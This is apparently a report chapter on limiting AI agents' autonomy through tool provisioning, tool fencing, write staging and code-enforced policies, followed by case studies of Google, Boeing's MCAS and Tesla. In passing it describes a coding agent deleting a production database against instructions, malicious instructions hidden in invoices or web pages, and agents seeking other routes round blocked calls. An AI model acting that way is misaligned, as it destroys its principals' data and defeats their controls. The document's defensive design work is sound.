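The system also limits how many times an agent can repeat a loop, keeps a log that nobody can alter, and passes the user's identity to each tool. The tool can then block anything that user isn't allowed to do. Without this check, a junior employee might get a restricted action done by asking an agent with wider permissions.

A team that graded the specialists separately would underestimate the system's capability. Each one is at capability level 3 on ExxonMobil's scale, but together they can plan and complete a whole repair, which is level 4. ExxonMobil still limits the system to autonomy level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use.

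#### Tool provisioning

The simplest way to stop an agent from doing something is to withhold the tool it needs. For example, in October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Removing a tool achieves little if another tool can do the same job. An agent with no "delete file" tool can still delete files if it has command-line access. Teams also tend to add tools when an agent gets stuck, and have less reason to remove them afterwards. Safin and Balta's test is whether the agent has tools that its task doesn't need.

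#### Tool fencing

Sometimes an agent needs only part of what a tool can do. The team can restrict what the tool reaches, for example by letting a search tool read only one set of documents. The team can also restrict the values the tool accepts, for example by making a tool that updates case files reject any change to the field that records an official's decision.

As with the limits on a reactor's AI, a payment tool needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. Two different tools can also be dangerous in combination. Reading a private calendar and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the calendar. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a cautious policy could block all emails once the agent has read the calendar. That would prevent the leak, but it would also block harmless emails.

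#### Write staging

Write staging puts a draft between the agent and the official record. The agent can create or change the draft, but the record stays the same until a person or process commits it. This lowers an action from agency level 5 to level 4, because a draft is easy to discard. If the record system has no drafts, the team can build a separate holding area and have a person commit the entries, which slows the process.

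Staging helps only if someone notices the mistake while the entry is still a draft. If drafts become official automatically at midnight and nobody reads them, the errors still become official, just a few hours later. The same problem affects any action that a team calls reversible. ExxonMobil can undo its agents' data repairs, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair can lower data quality without any visible sign, in which case nobody would know to undo it.

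### A limit in the tool and an instruction to the model

A developer could write "never pay more than €500" in the agent's instructions, or program the payment tool to reject larger amounts. The two may look the same in a demonstration, because a good model usually follows instructions. But the tool will still reject a €5,000 payment if the model misreads the instruction, stops following it during a long task, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice.

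In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) calls restricting an agent through prompt instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one example, a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. Conventional access control would have prevented this by denying the agent permission to delete the data. Baracaldo thinks developers often rely on instructions because they are easy to write, and any rule can go into a prompt whether or not the model will follow it.

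*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes a system that lets a company add compliance guidance to a tool's description. This guidance may well improve the agent's choices, but it is still only an instruction, and the agent can read it and call the tool anyway. To check whether a design enforces a limit or only states it, a reviewer can ask whether anything outside the model would block the forbidden action if the model tried it.

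*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a strict fence, which checks every tool call against a formal policy before the call takes effect and blocks any call it can't evaluate. In simulated customer service tasks with five Qwen models, agents without the fence made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. Agents with it made none, because the fence blocks every forbidden call. The fence didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, provided it told them which rule they had broken. For four of the five models, this feedback led to more completed tasks than a refusal alone.

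On another set of tests, the fence also reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 57.9% to 5.9%. In these attacks, someone gives the agent malicious instructions directly. The attacks that still worked probably used calls that the policy allowed. The Qwen models were fairly small, so stronger agents might respond differently to being blocked, for example by looking for another way to get the same result.

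*Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. When the policy blocks a call, the system returns the refusal to the agent, which can then try something else, so the user doesn't have to deal with every blocked call. A malicious web page that the agent reads later can't change the policy. But the model that writes the policy may misunderstand the request, and the system will then enforce the wrong limits.

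Rules that people write can be wrong too. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into automatic checks, warns that a check with no judgment of its own will apply a faulty rule exactly as written. If an airline's rule omits an exception for bereaved passengers, the check will refuse them all, whereas a person might notice the omission.

Developers can restore some judgment by having a second language model check each call, but this is slow, and the second model can also make mistakes. When the NOMOS researchers rebuilt one such system, their version made simulated airline conversations take 74% longer on average, while a conventional check took microseconds.

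Some rules are too vague for code to enforce. A program can check whether a payment exceeds €500, but Baracaldo points out that no program can reliably enforce "don't flatter the user," because even researchers disagree about what counts as flattery. For such rules, an instruction or a second model may be the best option. The team should then set the agent's other limits assuming that it will sometimes break the rule.

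### A checkpoint that gave way to escalation

Safin and Balta apply their tactics to a public-sector organisation that continually receives PDFs, receipts and emails with attachments. An agent works out which unit should handle each item, summarises it, and emails it to that unit.

The organisation already had a document system that the agent could use. The team restricted the connection so that the agent could read case records but write only what it needed for classifying and sending. It then added a tool that extracts text from documents and one that sends email. The email tool raised the agent's agency level from 3 to 4.

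The team also delegated two subtasks to agents. One agent writes a summary, and the other combines it with the results of the organisation's existing classifiers and writes a justification for the proposed unit. The justification goes into the audit trail and makes it easier for an expert to review an item, but it doesn't record how the classifiers reached their result. A language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong choice, so an auditor should compare the justification with the document itself.

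One possible design for the final step was a checkpoint, where an expert reviewed the classification, summary and justification before the email went out. As the classifiers improved, the team judged that errors were now too rare to justify reviewing everything. The version in use has an escalation instead, which sends an item to an expert only if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The agent therefore works at autonomy level 5 on items that meet the threshold and level 4 on the rest.

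The team considered write staging but decided against it. It classed an email as reversible because the recipient would notice a misdirected item and could correct the mistake. That is reasonable for an invoice that reaches the wrong office, but less convincing for a medical letter, because the wrong people will have read it even if they forward it to the right unit.

### What the change saves and what it costs

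Safin and Balta don't give the classifier's accuracy or the confidence threshold, so the numbers below are invented to show how a team could make the decision.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 items a day and would send 30 to the wrong unit. A review takes one minute, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the items they check. The 150 items with the lowest agent confidence scores contain 70% of the errors, or 21 of the 30.

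| Design | Review time per day | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 hours | 30 |
| Escalate the 150 least certain items | 2.5 hours | About 13 |
| Review all 1,000 items | 16.7 hours | 6 |

With escalation, reviewers see 21 errors and miss about four of them. Another nine errors are in the 850 items that nobody reviews, so about 13 go uncaught in total.

Escalation is much more efficient than full review. Reviewers spend about nine minutes for each error they catch among the 150 uncertain items. Reviewing the other 850 would take another 14.2 hours and catch about seven more errors, at roughly two hours each. Full review is therefore worthwhile only if a misdirected item creates more than two hours of work for the organisation.

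The comparison also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in both designs. Full review would occupy at least two people all day, and 97% of what they read would be correct. If fatigue reduced the share of errors they caught from 80% to 56%, full review would also leave about 13 errors, while requiring nearly seven times the work.

Escalation's weak point is the confidence score. If the score were no better than chance, the 150 escalated items would contain only 15% of the errors, and about 26 errors would remain each day. Nobody would discover this from the escalated items alone. The organisation could guard against it by also reviewing 50 randomly chosen confident items each day. In a month of 20 working days, reviewers would check 1,000 of these items and would normally find about eight errors. If they found 20, the team would know that it could no longer trust the threshold.

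### If the agent writes to an official record

Now suppose the agent enters each item in an official register instead of emailing it. A misdirected email might take 20 minutes to sort out, but a wrong entry might take five hours because an official has to cancel it formally. The number of errors is the same in both cases. The table adds the time spent correcting them to the review time.

| Design | Email | Official record | Official record with staging |
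|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 hours | 150 hours | 24 hours |
| Escalate 150 items | 7 hours | 69 hours | 13 hours |
| Review all items | 19 hours | 47 hours | 21 hours |

Escalation takes the least time overall for email, but full review does for the official record, because each extra error it catches takes two hours to find and saves five. The team should therefore keep the checkpoint, even though the model is as accurate as before.

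The last column assumes that each entry stays a draft for a day, and that the receiving unit notices 90% of the wrong entries and corrects each in 20 minutes. Escalation then becomes the cheapest option again. If the team reduces the agent's agency from level 5 to level 4, it can give the agent more autonomy. Safin and Balta likewise write that staging would have been justified if the agent had written directly to an official case record.

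The 90% figure needs testing because the receiving units are now a barrier too. They may be good at spotting items that don't belong to them, but they can't notice items that never reach them. If the register requires someone to commit each draft by hand, the organisation has a checkpoint again, with 1,000 approvals a day.

The harm from some errors can't sensibly be measured in hours. If a wrong entry could stop someone's benefits, the organisation might require a person to approve every such entry, whatever the table shows. It could require approval only for that type of item and keep using escalation for receipts.

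### How far the method has been tested

Safin and Balta's other example is a service that matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent reads each programme's conditions and turns them into rules that a computer can apply, without a person approving individual rules. A fence confines the rules to a sandbox, where they can't reach other systems. When someone applies, there is a checkpoint where they confirm the service's description of their project, and an escalation that shows them any programme for which the rules give no clear answer.

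These safeguards leave a gap because the applicant checks the description of the project but not the rules. If the agent has misread a condition, the service could reject, with high confidence, every applicant whose eligibility depends on it, and they would not know to complain because they would never see the programme. Safin and Balta grade the agent's rule-writing at level 4, as reversible, but later describe the example as managing "irreversible rule generation." A team could reduce the risk by having an expert approve each rule once, which takes far less time than reviewing every application.

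Both examples come from public services, and neither includes a comparison with a design the team produced without the method. Safin and Balta also acknowledge that their list of tactics is incomplete and that the tactics may not work as well in other organisations or under other laws. Some problems lie outside the two scales. If a database returns out-of-date records, an agent may act on them however carefully the team has set its autonomy and agency.

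## Cases in which an early assumption about human control shaped a design

Safin and Balta's examples include no comparison, so they can't show whether grading a system early changes what a team builds. Three well-known projects offer another kind of evidence, because in each a company made an early assumption about human control that later events tested. Google expected drivers to watch the road while its car drove. Boeing expected pilots to correct a fault in the 737 MAX immediately. Tesla expected its cars to eventually need no driver, and sold them with the hardware it thought that would require.

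### Google's motorway product

In 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, was planning a system that would drive on motorways and hand over to the driver in difficult situations. According to Gulf Times, John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the company had seen this as a quick way to reach the market. Matousek writes in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that the system was called "AutoPilot" and let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. It would be level 2 on SAE's scale.

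That autumn, Google lent its Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the test. The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. Google had also warned that it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to Crider (2020).

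The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but many stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. Others texted, curled their eyelashes or fell asleep. Krafcik said Google shut the project down after a few weeks. Paying customers would probably have been no more careful, since they would not have had an employer watching them.

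Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but even a driver who responds to an alert may not understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. Krafcik called this a loss of "contextual awareness". Google's 2015 account supports the decision with a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to take control, enough time for a car at 65 mph to cover about 490 metres. The study came out in August 2015, years after Google made the decision, so it can't have influenced it.

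Google then designed a car with no role for a driver. In *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (2015), project director Chris Urmson describes the goal as a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving". The prototype had no pedals or steering wheel, according to Fortune (2015). That autumn Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a Google car on public roads (Waymo, *On the road with self-driving car user number one*, 2016).

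Google changed its approach before it had sold anything, so it had no customers to compensate or cars to recall. The main drawback was delay. In 2015 the company hoped to bring its technology to market by 2020, but Waymo did not begin offering driverless freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025, 13 years after the employee tests.

The tests may have had less influence than this account suggests. "To be honest, we didn't always have this as our plan," Google wrote in 2015. But *Waymo*, a page by X, the Google laboratory where the project started, describes the project's aim in 2009 as improving road safety "by removing the driver entirely". Google also wanted to serve people who can't drive, and in 2012 it had put Mahan in the driver's seat of a Prius, with a test driver and a police escort. Co-founder Sergey Brin gave cheaper transport as another goal, according to Time.

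These accounts are compatible if Google always hoped to remove the driver and saw the motorway system as something to sell in the meantime. In that case, the tests led Google to drop the motorway system but did not change its long-term goal. All the accounts come from Google or its managers, who had an interest in presenting the driverless car as a lesson learned from safety tests. Still, Google wanted a quick product and gave one up soon after watching people use it, which is fairly good evidence that the tests mattered.

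### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail.

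MCAS followed a fixed rule, so it was not AI, and the nuclear regulators would class it as automation. But it acted without asking the pilots, and Boeing relied on them to correct it if it acted at the wrong time.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how Boeing assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer. Boeing expected them to recognise the movement readily and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also expected them to adjust the trim immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure, which includes turning off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions about flight controls on all its aircraft, as Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)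 guidance allowed.

On this basis, Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It checked the classification by having pilots deal with a moving stabilizer in a simulator. The test did not include the faults that might cause the movement, such as a bad reading from the sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the air. The simulator pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose, because in flight a bad sensor reading would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall and trigger alerts about speed and altitude.

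In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept its classification.

#### How the classification affects the sensors

The aircraft had two of these angle sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, listed this reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the first crash.

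The NTSB writes that hazard classifications "drive the safety requirements" for equipment, procedures and training. Under the usual targets, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 hours. A system that relies on one sensor then meets the target for a major hazard but misses the target for a catastrophic one by a factor of 5,000. If two sensors had to agree, and they failed independently, the chance of a false activation in any hour would be 1 in 40 billion.

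By the same numbers, if an activation that the pilots fail to correct destroys the aircraft, then with a single sensor they have to correct all but one in 5,000 to keep such losses below one in a billion hours. In the barrier formula, d would have to be at least 0.9998. Boeing didn't estimate d in this way. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that there were no methods for evaluating how likely human error was with a particular design.

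#### What the pilots did

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it several times, then used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When they turned it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and landed safely.

A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day, with the same difference between the sensor readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time but did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

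The FAA's first response again relied on pilots. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive that described what a faulty sensor might do and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later, one sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight began to read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest the motor was on again shortly before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

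None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could trigger before assuming that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions.

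Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020, after Boeing had corrected the design. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the total cost at more than $18 billion. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

Boeing would have found a single sensor very hard to justify if it had classified the hazard as catastrophic instead of major. But the NTSB does not say that the classification led Boeing to use one sensor. MCAS extended an older system for trimming the aircraft, so Boeing may have carried over the sensor arrangement and found that the classification allowed it. The US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation also blamed commercial pressure to compete with Airbus.

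### Tesla's hardware for a future without drivers

On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware to drive themselves much more safely than a person could. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduces the announcement. The hardware consisted of eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Tesla planned to add the driving ability later through software updates. At first, the new cars lacked some features of older ones, including automatic emergency braking.

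Elon Musk was more specific at a press conference that day, saying that all new Teslas had the hardware necessary for "Level 5 Autonomy". *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes the statement and finds that Tesla made a similar claim on its website until August 2024. In May 2017 Musk wrote that a drive across the country without human help was "just software limited".

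Tesla had therefore made two assumptions about human control. For the time being, a driver would supervise the car and catch its mistakes. Later, better software would make the driver unnecessary, and the cars' computers and cameras would be good enough to run it. (Tesla's later grading of its city-street software as level 2 concerns only the first assumption.)

| Hardware version | In new cars from | What happened to it |
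|---|---|---|
| 2 | October 2016 | Tesla gave buyers of its self-driving package a free upgrade to version 3 |
| 3 | 2019 | Musk said in 2026 that it can't drive unsupervised and needs a new computer and cameras |
| 4 | 2023 | Tesla expects it to run unsupervised driving in customers' cars |

The date for version 3 comes from Quartz (2026), while the court order gives 2021. Version 4 brought a more powerful computer and cameras with a wider view, partly to reduce blind spots.

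Musk first said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the version 3 computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package, and that this would be "painful and difficult". In October 2025, the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said Tesla had "not completely given up" on version 3. Musk confirmed on an earnings call in April 2026 that version 3 "simply does not have the capability", though Tesla "did think at one point it would have that" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

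Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Version 3 has one-eighth the bandwidth of version 4. He said bandwidth is the main bottleneck for an autoregressive transformer, a type of AI model that produces its output one piece at a time. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, the year after Tesla's announcement, so Tesla promised that its hardware was sufficient before anyone could know what the software would need. A different kind of software might need less bandwidth, but Tesla has not found one that lets version 3 cars drive unsupervised.

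#### What the promise cost

About four million cars have version 3 hardware, according to Quartz, though not all their owners bought the self-driving package, which sold for up to $15,000. Musk said in April that buyers could trade in their car at a discount or have its computer and cameras replaced. Ordinary service centres would be too slow for the replacements, so Tesla would need small factories in major cities. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) predicted that either remedy would be costly. If a replacement cost Tesla $1,000, converting all four million cars would cost $4 billion.

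Tesla has not yet paid most of that cost. In July it had no firm plan for the upgrades, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company passed over a popular question about them in October. On 3 December, Musk agreed to let owners of version 3 cars transfer the package to a new car and get a discount, but gave no amounts, dates or conditions, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026).

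Tesla also faces a lawsuit from customers. In August 2025 the court allowed certain California buyers of the package to sue as a group over the hardware claim, but it did not decide whether Tesla had misled them. The buyer representing them paid $8,000 in 2017 for Tesla's two driver-assistance packages.

Version 4 may be enough. Tesla has a robotaxi service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. In October it expected to bring the robotaxis' software to customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Musk plans to release unsupervised driving gradually, as Tesla confirms each area is safe. That would be level 4, because the system would work only within an operational domain, whereas Musk's 2016 claim was about level 5. Years ago Musk called self-driving systems that depend on maps brittle, but Tesla is now building its own maps to fix problems with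 speed limits and parking (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*).

Tesla's level 5 label doesn't seem to have determined the hardware. A car with no driver needs backups for braking, steering and power, and the 2016 announcement mentions none of these, although the cars may have had some. Engineers also couldn't have worked out from the label how much memory bandwidth to provide, because a level specifies which jobs the machine must do without a person, but not how hard those jobs will be. Tesla had a commercial reason to make the claim early, since it could charge for self-driving years before it could deliver it.

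### Did the classification cause the design?

These cases are better evidence of how assumptions shape a design than of how grades do, because none of these companies is known to have graded its system on an autonomy scale and then chosen an architecture to suit the grade. SAE published its first levels in 2014, so Google could not have used them in 2012. Boeing classified how serious a fault would be, not how autonomous MCAS was. Musk applied an SAE level to hardware, but SAE grades the driving feature in use.

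If an assumption causes a design, changing the assumption should change the design. Google's case comes closest to showing this. Its view of drivers changed within weeks, while its cars and software stayed much the same, and it dropped the motorway system, which depended on drivers. But Google already had other reasons to want a driverless car. A company with only the motorway system to sell might have seen the same videos and added a better driver monitor.

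At Boeing, the classification and the design probably influenced each other. The NTSB explains that the classification determined which safety requirements the equipment had to meet. But in 2016 Boeing revised MCAS first and then checked whether the old classification still applied. An early classification can also make a wrong assumption harder to notice, because later reviewers tend to ask whether anything has changed rather than whether the original judgement was right.

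Tesla's label mostly described hardware the company had already chosen. Its decision to sell that hardware before the software existed had greater consequences. If Tesla had promised only supervised driving, it could have installed the same cameras and computer in 2016 and would owe its customers much less today.

In all three cases, it mattered a great deal whether the company tested its assumption under realistic conditions. Google let ordinary commuters use the system for weeks and learned that its assumption about them was wrong. Boeing tested pilots without the alerts that would accompany a real fault, and kept its classification. Tesla could not test its hardware under realistic conditions because nobody had written the software it would run. A grade can prompt a team to run such a test, but Google ran one without a published scale.

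The three cases are also a biased sample. People still write about them because one company abandoned a product, one had two fatal crashes and one made a promise to millions of drivers. Projects in which the grade made no difference leave little to write about, so if 100 teams graded their systems early and only five changed their designs as a result, those five would be the most likely to appear in a report.

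### What a study of design teams would need to show

Observing design teams at work would give much better evidence, but none of the research on autonomy scales discussed so far followed teams from choosing a grade to finishing an architecture and compared them with teams that had no grade.

The closest evidence is a remark in Kim and colleagues' workshop that carmakers start from a level and then turn to specific features. This suggests that levels enter the process early but may have little influence on the detailed design, where engineers choose the sensors and backups.

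A researcher could ask 40 teams to design the same system, such as an AI adviser for a control room. Half the teams would grade the level of human control before drawing an architecture, and the other half would grade it afterwards. Reviewers who didn't know which teams were which would then count the safeguards that would still work if the operator missed an error. If both groups included about the same number, grading first probably had little effect on the designs.

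The experiment would also need a third group that estimates how often the operator will catch an error but never assigns a grade. If its designs were as good as those of the teams that graded first, the benefit would come from thinking about the operator, and the scale would add little.
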